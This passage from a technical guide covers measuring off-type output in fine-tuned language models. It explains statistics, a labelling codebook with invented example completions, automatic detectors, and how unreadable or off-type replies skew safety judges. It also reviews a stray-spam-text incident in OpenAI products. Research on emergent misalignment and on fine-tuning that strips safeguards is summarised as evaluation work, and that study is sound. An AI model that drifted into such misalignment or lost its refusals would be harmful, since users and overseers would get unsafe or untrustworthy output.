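Pairing cuts the interval to less than half its width. Ignoring the clustering makes the interval too narrow, and ignoring the pairing makes it too wide. The last method does both, and it gives almost the same answer here only because the two errors happen to cancel.

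With so few prompts, it helps to check the result without assuming a normal distribution. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the eight non-zero differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Only six of the 256 possible combinations of signs give a total at least as far from zero as 20. That is a probability of 2.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This supports a claim about prompts from these eight domains, but it is much weaker evidence about new domains, because half of the rise comes from French news. If the tester adds up the differences within each domain and flips the signs of the five non-zero totals, 6 of the 32 combinations (19%) are at least as extreme as the observed result. An evaluation's precision depends on how many separate sources its problems come from (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026), so the number of domains matters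 when planning the prompt set.

The design is also too small to establish what happened within any one domain. Failures on French news rose from 14% to 34%, but there were only five French news prompts. Even if all five had got worse, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. This result is a reason to write more French prompts, and it still belongs in the report because an overall figure may not show it. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same even though two of them had changed.

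#### Planning the size of the test

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, and calculates it as 2.8 standard errors. In the example above, that is about 5.7 points. Halving it would take four times as many prompts, or 160. Kaplan's own tests used 30 questions with six paraphrases each. The smallest change they could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

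If a comparison finds no difference, the tester should report how large a difference the test could have missed, which is more informative than "no significant change". Kaplan does this with a 90% interval. In the example, if the two checkpoints had failed equally often and the standard error had been the same, the test could have ruled out a change of more than about 3.3 points in either direction.

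Adding control arms also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four models make six pairs, and if each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 26%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and argues that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. In a small test, naming one main comparison in the locked plan and treating the rest as exploratory is simpler.

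### Forecasting rarer failures

A model that fails once in 100,000 completions will almost certainly pass a test of 400 completions, but it could still fail every day in a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from smaller tests. The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a completion of that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny for most prompts and much higher for a few.

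The method measures how quickly the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the worst prompts, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the worst prompt in a much larger collection. When they forecast the worst among 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

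Forty prompts with ten samples each are not enough for this. Ten samples can't distinguish a probability of 0.1% from zero, and the ten worst prompts would make up a quarter of the set, too large a share to count as extreme. Even with hundreds of prompts, the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword directly from the model. A tester could similarly read the probability of common first tokens of code, though this would miss switches that begin in other ways. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes newer approaches, some of which use the model's internal activations to guide the estimate.

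The forecasts are also reliable only if the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use. The 40 locked prompts don't meet this condition, because the tester chose them to be unambiguous, and real users often write prompts that are short, vague or in two languages. A developer who wants a forecast therefore needs a separate random sample of real prompts.

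## Classifying the outputs by hand

The hypothetical test of 40 prompts produces 400 completions per model, and someone has to decide which are off-type. A codebook contains the written rules for that decision. The tester should try it on the pilot completions before including it in the locked plan.

### The codebook

Each completion gets one of six labels.

| Label | When to use it | Off-type? |
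|---|---|---|
| Proper type throughout | The whole completion is of the expected type, however dull or false it is | No |
| Wrong type from the start | The completion opens in a type that the prompt gave no reason for | Yes |
| Switch partway | The completion opens in the proper type, and a wrong type appears later | Yes |
| Mixed but justified | There is a second type, but the prompt or the story gives a reason for it | No |
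| Unreadable or repetitive | The text makes no sense or goes round in a loop | No, but report the count |
| Refusal or empty | The model declines to continue or writes nothing | No, but report the count |

Raters count a second type only if it meets the usual minimum of a full clause, code statement or HTML element, and they log anything shorter as stray text. For example, Oh and colleagues found that models overused bilingual notation in Korean answers, repeating a term in English or in Chinese characters. The repeated terms may irritate a reader, but they are too short to change the label.

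Some cases need rules of their own:

- Markdown headings, bold text and bullet points count as prose, because chat models use them routinely. A program inside a Markdown code block still counts as code.
- If two labels fit, the off-type one takes priority. A loop of "import os" after a recipe is the wrong type from the start, and so is an English refusal of a Spanish request.
- For every off-type completion, the rater records the wrong type, which the tester needs to calculate concentration, and whether the answer is still intact.
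- For a switch partway, the rater marks the first off-type character. A short program then converts this to a token position.

Unreadable text needs its own label because it can distort other counts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the same problem in emergent misalignment studies, where a judge model meant to detect harmful answers also marks down word salad, so the measured rate of harmful answers rises when fluency falls.

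Excluding unreadable text altogether also has a drawback, because it leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set to score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored only the coherent answers. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The simplest solution is to report the off-type rate among all completions and among the readable ones. If 100 of 400 completions are unreadable and 30 of the readable ones are off-type, the two rates are 7.5% and 10%.

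### Five examples

These completions are invented.

| Opening in the prompt | Completion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Le marché ouvre à sept heures." | "Les clients arrivent tôt. À midi, il ne reste plus de pain." | Proper type throughout |
| "My neighbour plays loud music at night." | `import time` and, on the next line, `time.sleep(28800)` | Wrong type from the start (code) |
| "Querida abuela, te escribo desde la playa." | "Hace sol y el agua está tibia. Tomorrow we are visiting the castle." | Switch partway (English), from "Tomorrow" |
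| "Peel the apples and slice them thinly." | "Toss them with sugar. `<b>Bake for 40 minutes.</b>`" | Switch partway (HTML), answer intact |
| "清晨，我们沿着湖边散步。" | "小店门上写着：“Sorry, we are closed.”我们只好继续走。" | Mixed but justified |

The recipe is borderline because the tags only make a sentence bold, which Markdown could also do. The tags still count as unrequested HTML, but the rater has noted that the answer is intact, so the tester can also calculate the rate without such cases.

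The Chinese completion describes a shop with an English sign on its door, "Sorry, we are closed," and then the walkers move on. The sign is a full clause, which is long enough to count as a second type, but the story gives a clear reason for the English. If the narrator had continued in English, the completion would be labeled as switching partway, starting from the first word after the sign.

### Blind rating by two people

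Raters should not know which model wrote a completion. The tester pools the completions from all models, shuffles them and replaces the file names with random codes. Each rater sees one completion at a time, with its prompt. Someone other than the raters keeps the key to the codes until the labels are final.

Medical trials offer evidence that blinding assessors matters when an outcome requires judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites an analysis of subjective yes-or-no outcomes in which unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of a treatment's effect, by 36% on average. Four analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes found almost no difference. Trials without blinding may also have other faults, but *The impact of blinding on trial results* covers three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same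 trials, and concludes that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

Blinding will be imperfect, because a rater who has seen thirty needless Python programs can guess that the next one came from the same model. But a program is easy to label regardless of which model wrote it. Bias is more likely in borderline cases such as the recipe, where the source is harder to guess.

Two people label every completion independently. They then discuss their disagreements, still without the key, and a third person decides any case they can't settle. If a disagreement exposes a gap in the codebook, the raters write down a ruling and apply it to similar completions from every model. The tester keeps the original labels, since only those show how well the raters agreed before they talked.

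### Cohen's kappa

Two raters can agree often just because nearly every completion gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if their labels were unrelated, as *Beyond kappa* explains. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the share of completions that one rater gave a label by the share that the other rater gave the same label, then adds up the results for all the labels.

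Suppose two raters each mark 18 of 100 completions as off-type. Both mark the same 14 as off-type and the same 78 as on-type, so they agree on 92%. Chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.82, or about 70%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.73, which means the raters achieved 73% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The same 92% agreement can give very different values when off-type completions are rarer. In every row below, each rater marks four completions that the other does not.

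| Off-type for both | Off-type for one rater only | On-type for both | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 78 | 70.5% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 8 | 90 | 88.7% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 8 | 92 | 92.3% | −0.04 |

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes similar cases, including one with high agreement and a negative kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* argues that kappa does not credit raters for correctly recognising that most cases belong to one class. The criticism is fair, but the low values in this table also reflect a real problem, since the raters in the second row agreed on only two of the ten completions that either of them had marked.

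Rare categories also make kappa unstable, because it then depends on a few labels. If only two of 100 completions are off-type and both raters find both, kappa is 1. If one rater misses one of them, agreement is still 99%, but kappa falls to 0.66. If that rater misses both, agreement is 98% and kappa is zero.

Domingues and colleagues had this problem when they compared judge models with a human annotator on eight kinds of bad behaviour, using about 22 test answers for each. For answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, one judge's kappa was 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.63. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking kappa for each category. In a small test, the full table of counts is even more informative because it shows how few completions each value depends on.

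### What automatic detectors miss

Software can label thousands of completions in minutes. The table gives the expected results of four common methods on the five examples, based on how each method works.

| Completion | Script check | Language identification, by sentence | Python parser | Judge model with a label for Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French market | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
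| Python about noise | Misses it | Misses it | Correct | Correct |
| Spanish letter | Misses it | Correct | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recipe with HTML | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Chinese shop sign | False alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct |

#### Scripts and languages

A script check relies on the Unicode Consortium's standard, which assigns characters to scripts such as Han, Cyrillic and Latin. It does badly on these examples because none contains the kind of failure it detects best, such as Chinese text after an English prompt. *SASFT* (2025) uses this method to find unexpected Chinese, Russian and Korean, but notes that it can't separate English from French. This limitation affects many languages, since 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages use the Latin script, according to *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026).

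Extra rules can reduce a detector's false alarms but also make it miss real cases. The script detector that Choo and colleagues built ignores web addresses, function names and words that start with a capital letter. They checked 10,937 detections by hand and found only nine false alarms. They also argue that the detector misses practically nothing, because Unicode assigns characters to scripts by fixed rules. But they checked only flagged text, so they couldn't find cases missed because of the exclusions. Ignoring a capitalised English name in a Korean answer is usually harmless, but an ignored function name could be part of an unwanted program.

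Language identification can tell English from French, but it needs enough text. *Are you speaking my languages?* gives the example of "ja", which is a word in more than ten languages. The table therefore assumes a tool that skips sentences of four words or fewer, just as Marchisio and colleagues skipped lines of that length. Identifying each word separately produces too many errors for a strict rule. The system in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) labelled 93.3% of words correctly in a validation set. At that rate, it would mislabel about 13 words in a 200-word completion, so a rule that rejected any completion containing a foreign word would reject almost all of them.

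#### Code

A strict Python parser accepts only valid programs, so it would reject a French article that turns into Python, as well as a program that the token limit cut off mid-statement. But it would accept the single word "Bonjour", which is a valid Python expression. Checking line by line helps with the article but makes it more likely that ordinary words will be accepted as Python.

More tolerant parsers have the opposite weakness. Tree-sitter, a tool that code editors use, gives useful results even when the text contains syntax errors, so a result doesn't prove the text is code. A tester would have to count the errors it marks.

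Classifiers that learn from examples don't need fixed grammar rules, but they depend on those examples. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes one that labels each line as code or text. Its developers trained it on Stack Overflow code and Twitch chat messages, so it might do worse on a formal French news report. Short fragments are also hard to classify. In *Enhancing Source Code Classification Effectiveness via Prompt Learning Incorporating Knowledge Features* (2024), text that wasn't code accounted for almost half of a classifier's errors, and very short snippets accounted for nearly as many.

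#### Judge models

A judge model reads the prompt as well as the completion, so it can in principle tell whether code was appropriate. Its labels depend on the options in its instructions. Dubiński and colleagues used a judge that gives each answer either an alignment score from 0 to 100 or the label CODE, for Python unrelated to the question. In some experiments they added a second judge to separate real programs from a short Python template that they had requested in the prompt. For models trained on recipes, another judge checked for unrequested recipes.

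They discarded the unwanted programs and recipes before calculating how many answers were misaligned. That makes sense for their purpose, but a test for emission-type collapse has to count these outputs, which can be a large share of the total. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes code, refusals and incoherent answers, and uses an exclusion rate of about 20% as a guide for choosing training settings.

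Some judges have no label for unrequested code. The judge prompts in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) allow only a number as the answer, so the judge has to rate even an unrequested program on how well it aligns with human values. The judge may then count a program with security holes as misaligned, as happened in the insecure-code replication.

A current model with the whole codebook in its instructions would probably label all five examples correctly. It could still share a weakness with other judges, so the tester needs to compare its labels with human labels.

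### Checking a detector against hand labels

A rater who reads only the completions a detector flags can find false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 4,000 completions. A rater reads 100 of the flagged completions and finds 90 off-type, then reads 200 of the other 3,800 and finds four more.

| Group | Completions | Off-type in the sample | Estimated off-type |
|---|---|---|---|
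| Flagged | 200 | 90 of 100 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 3,800 | 4 of 200 | 76 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 256 (6.4%) |

The detector alone gave a figure of 5%, and it found about 70% of the off-type completions. The estimate of 76 missed cases is rough, with a 95% interval of about 30 to 190. Reading more of the unflagged completions would narrow the interval.

The tester has to weight the two samples by the size of their groups, as in the table. Domingues and colleagues did a similar calculation with 425 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones and labelled blind by one person. On that sample, their two chosen judges, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, had kappas of 0.74 and 0.62 with the human labels. Weighting the answers to match the full collection lowered these to 0.59 and 0.53, though the weighted figures were much less precise.

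The two judges agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.80, so they may have shared some mistakes. Agreement between judge models can't replace a comparison with people. Some of the disagreements could also come from the annotator's errors, which a second annotator would have helped to find.

The hand-labelled sample should include outputs from every model in the comparison. A detector that misses SQL would make a fine-tuned model look better if only that model wrote SQL. Domingues and colleagues found that every judge they examined agreed less with the human labels on answers from models outside the most common family in their sample.

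### What manual reading found in Qwen3-4B

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, show how much reading the answers can matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small assistant model, on harmless data to see whether it could also cause emergent misalignment. Five datasets covered medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. Others taught the model a particular writing style or formats such as SQL. Each model answered 48 questions 15 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

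Several models showed emergent misalignment under the usual scoring method. But when Hao and Andrews read the answers that the judge had called misaligned, many didn't seem misaligned.

| Type of answer | Example | Why they excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour taught in training | Risky financial advice from a model trained to give it | The model had learned what the data taught |
| Training style or format in an unrelated answer | A comic monologue in reply to a question about scuba diving without lessons, or SQL and JSON in reply to users' questions | Overfitting to the training data |
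| Mistake from lack of knowledge | A claim that it is safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet | Loss of ability, not a change of character |

They wanted to count only answers that suggested a general shift towards a harmful character. To do this on a larger scale, they gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to ignore the first two types. This lowered the measured rates, but the finance and fiction models still showed traces of emergent misalignment on some kinds of question.

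Hao and Andrews say their manual checks confirmed that the new instructions "aggressively" filtered out the unwanted types. An aggressive filter may also remove genuine cases, and they acknowledge that overfitting and a change of character can overlap. In the post, they don't report how many answers they read or how closely readers agreed. The new judge also wasn't blind, because it had information on what each model was trained on.

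A coder using the codebook for emission types would classify these answers differently. SQL and JSON replies to everyday questions are off-type, but the scuba monologue and the advice about the outlet are not, because both are English prose, even if the advice is dangerous.

Jan Betley, who co-wrote the original work on emergent misalignment, replied in a comment that he had revised the original judge prompt many times and checked by hand that it worked as intended on GPT-4o's answers. The prompt included the CODE label because models trained on code sometimes answer with code for no reason. He added that the label makes no sense for models trained on other kinds of data.

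Betley also distinguished between showing that emergent misalignment exists and measuring how strong it is. A few clear examples can show that it exists, and whether the reported rate is 5% or 15% then matters less. But anyone who claims that one model is more misaligned than another has to make sure that the difference doesn't come from overfitted answers. A test for emission-type collapse always compares a fine-tuned model with its original, so it needs the stricter standard.

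### Objections to hand reading

Most completions are easy to label because types such as Python code and French prose look very different, but some labels are open to dispute. To check whether these matter, the tester can calculate the result twice, first counting every disputed completion as off-type and then counting none of them. If the fine-tuned model is clearly worse both times, the disputes don't affect the conclusion. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, the tester should report that the finding depends on the disputed labels.

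People labelling the completions may also see what they hope to see. Blinding them reduces this bias in the labels, but a developer could still choose misleading examples afterwards, such as five alarming programs to illustrate a 2% failure rate or five good French articles to illustrate a 20% rate. Choosing the examples at random avoids this, and publishing all the completions with their labels lets other people check.

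Hand reading is slow, but a small test keeps the work manageable. At 30 seconds per completion, 1,200 completions from three models would take each rater ten hours. At that speed, one person would need about 20 working years to read the 4.96 million answers scored by both judges in Domingues and colleagues' study.

Automation is better for collections of that size and for continuous monitoring of a model in use, provided that people regularly check samples of both flagged and unflagged text. An automated script check also catches small details that a careful reader would miss, such as a Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as a Latin "a" in most fonts. Hand reading is most useful for the locked set, for disputed cases and for new kinds of failure that no detector yet covers.

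## What average scores can support in capability and safety claims

Labelling the completions of three models takes each rater about ten hours, while computing a perplexity score takes minutes. A developer in a hurry might publish only the score and claim that fine-tuning left the model's abilities and safeguards intact. That claim depends on several assumptions that the score doesn't test.

### From an unchanged score to an intact model

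Written out in full, the argument has six steps, and only the first is a measurement.

| Step | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model has the same perplexity as the original on a test text. | Nowhere, if the tester scored both models in the same way |
| So it predicts every kind of text in the test as well as before. | Better predictions of product manuals can cancel out worse predictions of French news |
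| So it predicts the text its users work with as well as before. | The test may contain no French at all |
| So it writes as well as before. | A 0.5% chance of switching to code at each token raises perplexity by only 0.5% but affects 63% of 200-token completions |
| So it knows as much as before. | Gemma 3 1B kept answering in good English while its answers became wrong |
| So it refuses the same dangerous requests as before. | A model can lose a safeguard and keep every ability |

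The last step is the weakest because ordinary test text contains almost no refusals. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains a refusal, each passage is 200 tokens long, and fine-tuning cuts the model's probability of starting that refusal from 99% to 10%. The extra loss is 2.3 nats per refusal, which raises overall perplexity by about 0.001%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove safety features even when the data contain no harmful content.

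An unchanged score does support the narrower claim that fine-tuning hasn't wrecked the model's ability to predict text of the kind tested, because the model gives the true next token the same probability as before, averaged over that text. This claim depends on what counts as unchanged. If the developer ignores rises in perplexity of up to 1%, the probability of a typical 200-token passage could have fallen to about a seventh of its earlier value.

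### Evidence from compressed models

Some of the best evidence on whether good prediction implies ability comes from compression, which shrinks a finished model by quantization or by pruning (setting some weights to zero). Developers often check the compressed model by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia text, much as they might check a fine-tuned model.

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B in six ways and tested each version on ten financial tasks. The tasks involved assigning a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence, answering exam questions, or calculating figures from company reports. The losses below are in percentage points, relative to the uncompressed model. The classification average excludes a stock-movement task on which every version scored close to chance.

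| Compression method | Perplexity (7.22 before) | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical and exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Ranking the methods by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by points lost on classification tasks, but not on numerical questions. The GPTQ version had better perplexity than the AWQ version but lost more than three times as many points on the numerical questions. On FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company reports, the GPTQ version scored 36.9% and the AWQ version 45.8%.

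Perplexity was useful for spotting severe damage but unreliable for choosing among methods that had done little. Its rank correlation with numerical loss is 0.83, and the two pruned models ranked last on perplexity. GPTQ and RTN differ by only 0.4 points on numerical questions, too little to say which did more damage.

The researchers also scored the two groups of tasks differently. For classification, they compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed labels, which is close to what perplexity measures. For the other tasks, the model had to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. Perplexity may therefore have done worse on numerical questions partly because they required free-running generation. The outputs give this some support. The uncompressed models typically hit the token limit on fewer than 4% of questions, but the most damaged pruned model hit it on about 45%, usually with repetitive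 or wandering reasoning and no final answer.

#### Words that a model can use but not define

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 compressed models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to write sentences containing a word and, separately, to define it. Before compression, the small model Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At the lowest precision, about 2.6 bits per weight, it replied that the term was not a recognised English word. It still put "dirge" into every sentence, though one began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

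The researchers also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of the builds, each of which is one published file of a compressed model. The four shown below are all at the lowest precision.

| Build | Rise in perplexity | Fall in correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth's build) | 93.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | From 9.04 to 21,797 | Nearly total |

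The first two builds had almost the same rise in perplexity, but one lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions as the other. Absolute perplexity was no better at predicting how many words a model defined. Qwen2.5-3B at a somewhat higher precision had a perplexity of 15.38 and defined 47.1% of the words, while the uncompressed 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a perplexity of 15.29 and defined 67.8%. The two models share a tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

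The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Granite shows that the size of a rise in perplexity isn't enough to tell how much knowledge a model has lost. It doesn't show that a model can lose a lot of knowledge while its perplexity stays steady, because both models would have failed a test for unchanged perplexity. Across all nine builds, larger rises did go with larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the score for the unusable Qwen2.5-3B build was obviously bad.

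Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruning can leave perplexity almost unchanged while substantially harming performance on tasks that need knowledge, a result that both Ye and colleagues and Singh and colleagues cite. Compression is a different operation from fine-tuning, and none of these studies counted off-type completions. But the inference that a model knows as much as before because it predicts text as well as before is the same in both settings, and it failed for the pruned models.

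#### Averages of the right quantity

Using a benchmark score instead of perplexity removes some of these problems, but the score is still an average. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of individual answers changed between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same, because changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. With 1,000 questions, for example, 105 answers could become biased and 105 unbiased. A developer relying on the overall score would report no change, but comparing the original and quantized models question by question would reveal the new biased answers.

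### Off-type answers in safety tests

A safety test usually sends a model dangerous requests and uses a judge model to classify each reply as harmful or not. Off-type replies can raise or lower the measured rate of harmful replies, depending on how the judge classifies them.

In an invented example, a model complies with 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests, or 5%, before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it complies with 40, refuses 360 and answers the other 600 with irrelevant programs.

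| How the judge treats the programs | Measured harm rate | Apparent effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| As harmless | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | Slightly safer |
| As harmful | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | Far more dangerous |
| Left out | 40 of 400 (10%) | Twice as dangerous |

The three counts (600, 40 and 360) are more informative than any of the percentages.

#### Grounding safety in capability

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found this problem in real models. They argue that researchers who study fine-tuning and safety often choose their training settings arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare. For instance, two well-known methods for preserving safety were tested with different training settings, harmful questions and judges. They propose fine-tuning for a task with checkable answers, picking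 the settings that give the best accuracy, and then measuring safety, so that the safety result describes a model someone might use.

The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets had checkable answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), advanced science questions, multiple-choice school science (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested every saved model on 1,840 dangerous prompts from four safety benchmarks, using Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, as the main judge.

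For Qwen3-4B, the most accurate version on each task gave these results:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Replies judged harmful (27.0% before) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (answers are single letters) | 78.2% to 86.9% | 48.7% |
| BoolQ (answers are "True" or "False") | 87.2% to 90.1% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K (answers are worked solutions) | 57.7% to 72.8% | 8.5% |

These figures alone would suggest that training on school science questions made the model much more dangerous and training on reading questions made it much safer. When the researchers read the replies, they found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ often answered the safety prompts with a bare letter or word too. Llama Guard judged many of these replies unsafe. For example, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked the reply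 unsafe, although it helps no one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety.

Average scores don't explain why the harm score fell to 5.2% on BoolQ. The judge may have accepted many one-word replies as safe, or the model may have become more cautious. The harm score fell similarly on GSM8K, where the model learned to write full solutions, which suggests that harm scores can drop without one-word replies. Only counts of each kind of reply would show which explanation is right for BoolQ.

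Like the mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" or "False", these models don't strictly meet the definition of emission-type collapse because their answers are too short. The effect on the judge should still be similar, since neither a stray letter nor an irrelevant program answers the request.

The choice of safety test also affected the results. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked much safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. For the smallest Llama, the share of harmful replies often fell while the share that complied with the request rose. Fraser and colleagues had earlier found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

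Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's replies alongside their safety. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, and versions of Qwen3-4B with higher perplexity tended to have higher harm scores. High perplexity is a reasonable warning sign for stray letters, to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. It would be less reliable for loops or routine code, which can have low perplexity. Counting off-type replies is more direct, and a person can check a few hundred replies by hand.

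Their other suggestion is to rewrite the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. A model that answers everything with a letter could face multiple-choice questions in which one option is harmful, so that its answer would show whether it picks that option. This suits models that will only ever receive such questions, but it can't show how a model responds to an ordinary request.

OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-5.2 that the model's faster version, Instant, scored lower than its predecessor on a test of resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The company investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to an apparent decline in how the model handled some illicit requests. It had first removed prompts on which all its models were consistently safe, because these left little room for differences to appear. Including them in the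 average would have made the decline look smaller.

### Stray text in deployed products

During 2026, Chinese phrases advertising gambling and pornography appeared in the output of several OpenAI products. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr compiled a history in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in titles?", 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
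|---|---|
| Late January | Developers saw the phrases in messages and code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during long sessions |
| February | They also appeared in the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models |
| April | Developers regarded them as commonplace |
| 25 July | OpenAI's support team said it knew of the problem and expected future model updates to resolve it |
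| Mid-August | The phrases appeared in the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations |
| September | They became less common in titles, having almost vanished from replies |

On OpenAI's forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 wrote in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that they noticed the phrases only because OpenAI had flagged one of the responses. Another user posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex finished a sensible reply in Japanese, then added an Armenian word, a Chinese lottery phrase and a computer command. This user saw Chinese only in long conversations, and saw none when an older model did the same task. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a company reports similar text from GPT-5.4 in software its customers were already using.

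#### Competing explanations

ifanr's own explanation has two parts. First, the model that writes titles sometimes fails to stop when the title is complete, so it continues with whatever tokens come next. One faulty title went on to include what looked like the model's private reasoning about the required length. Second, OpenAI's tokenizer has many spam phrases in its vocabulary, because spam sites repeat the same phrases often enough for it to merge them into single tokens. According to a 2025 study that ifanr cites, 96 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens relate to gambling, pornography or pirated films. If OpenAI then removed spam from the training data, the model would have had little chance to learn what these tokens mean, and they might come up when it produces something close to gibberish.

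This explanation fits the examples, but it is an inference from a handful of titles, and OpenAI hasn't published how it generates them. Forum users have proposed others:

- **Failed tool calls.** A tool call is a structured message that asks other software to do something. Users in *GPT-5.2 fails to call tools properly* found such messages printed as ordinary text, in one case with gambling phrases mixed in.
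- **A particular setting.** The user who started *Is ChatGPT hacked?* could no longer reproduce the problem after removing two settings that control tool calls, but wasn't sure this was the cause.
- **Spam in the fine-tuning data.** One user suggested this without offering evidence beyond the phrases themselves.
- **Secret advertising tests.** Another user suspected these, also without direct evidence.

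Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, a failed tool call might let stray text appear, and the vocabulary might determine what that text is. Sources also disagree about which models have the problem. A reply in *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* claims that Google's Gemini and other vendors' models have it too, while ifanr says that models with clean vocabularies have never had it. Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish a common cause or a coordinated attack. The evidence also doesn't establish a fine-tuning failure.

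#### What routine evaluation noticed

In an earlier OpenAI case, in autumn 2025, users complained that Codex had got worse, and some saw it change language in the middle of a sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team traced the language changes to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the program may pick so that the output keeps to a required structure. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model was trained on, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In one example, a model began explaining some code in English and finished in Korean.

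The company's usage data and main product metrics had not immediately shown a decline. The team investigated because of public complaints, then added a better feedback tool that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Evaluations became useful once the engineers knew where to look. For example, tests on each type of hardware found slight problems with some older machines.

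Held-out perplexity would not have detected this fault, because it was in the code that picks tokens. The same applies to the server fault that put odd characters into some of Claude's output in 2025. Neither fault came from fine-tuning, but both would have looked to users much like a mild collapse.

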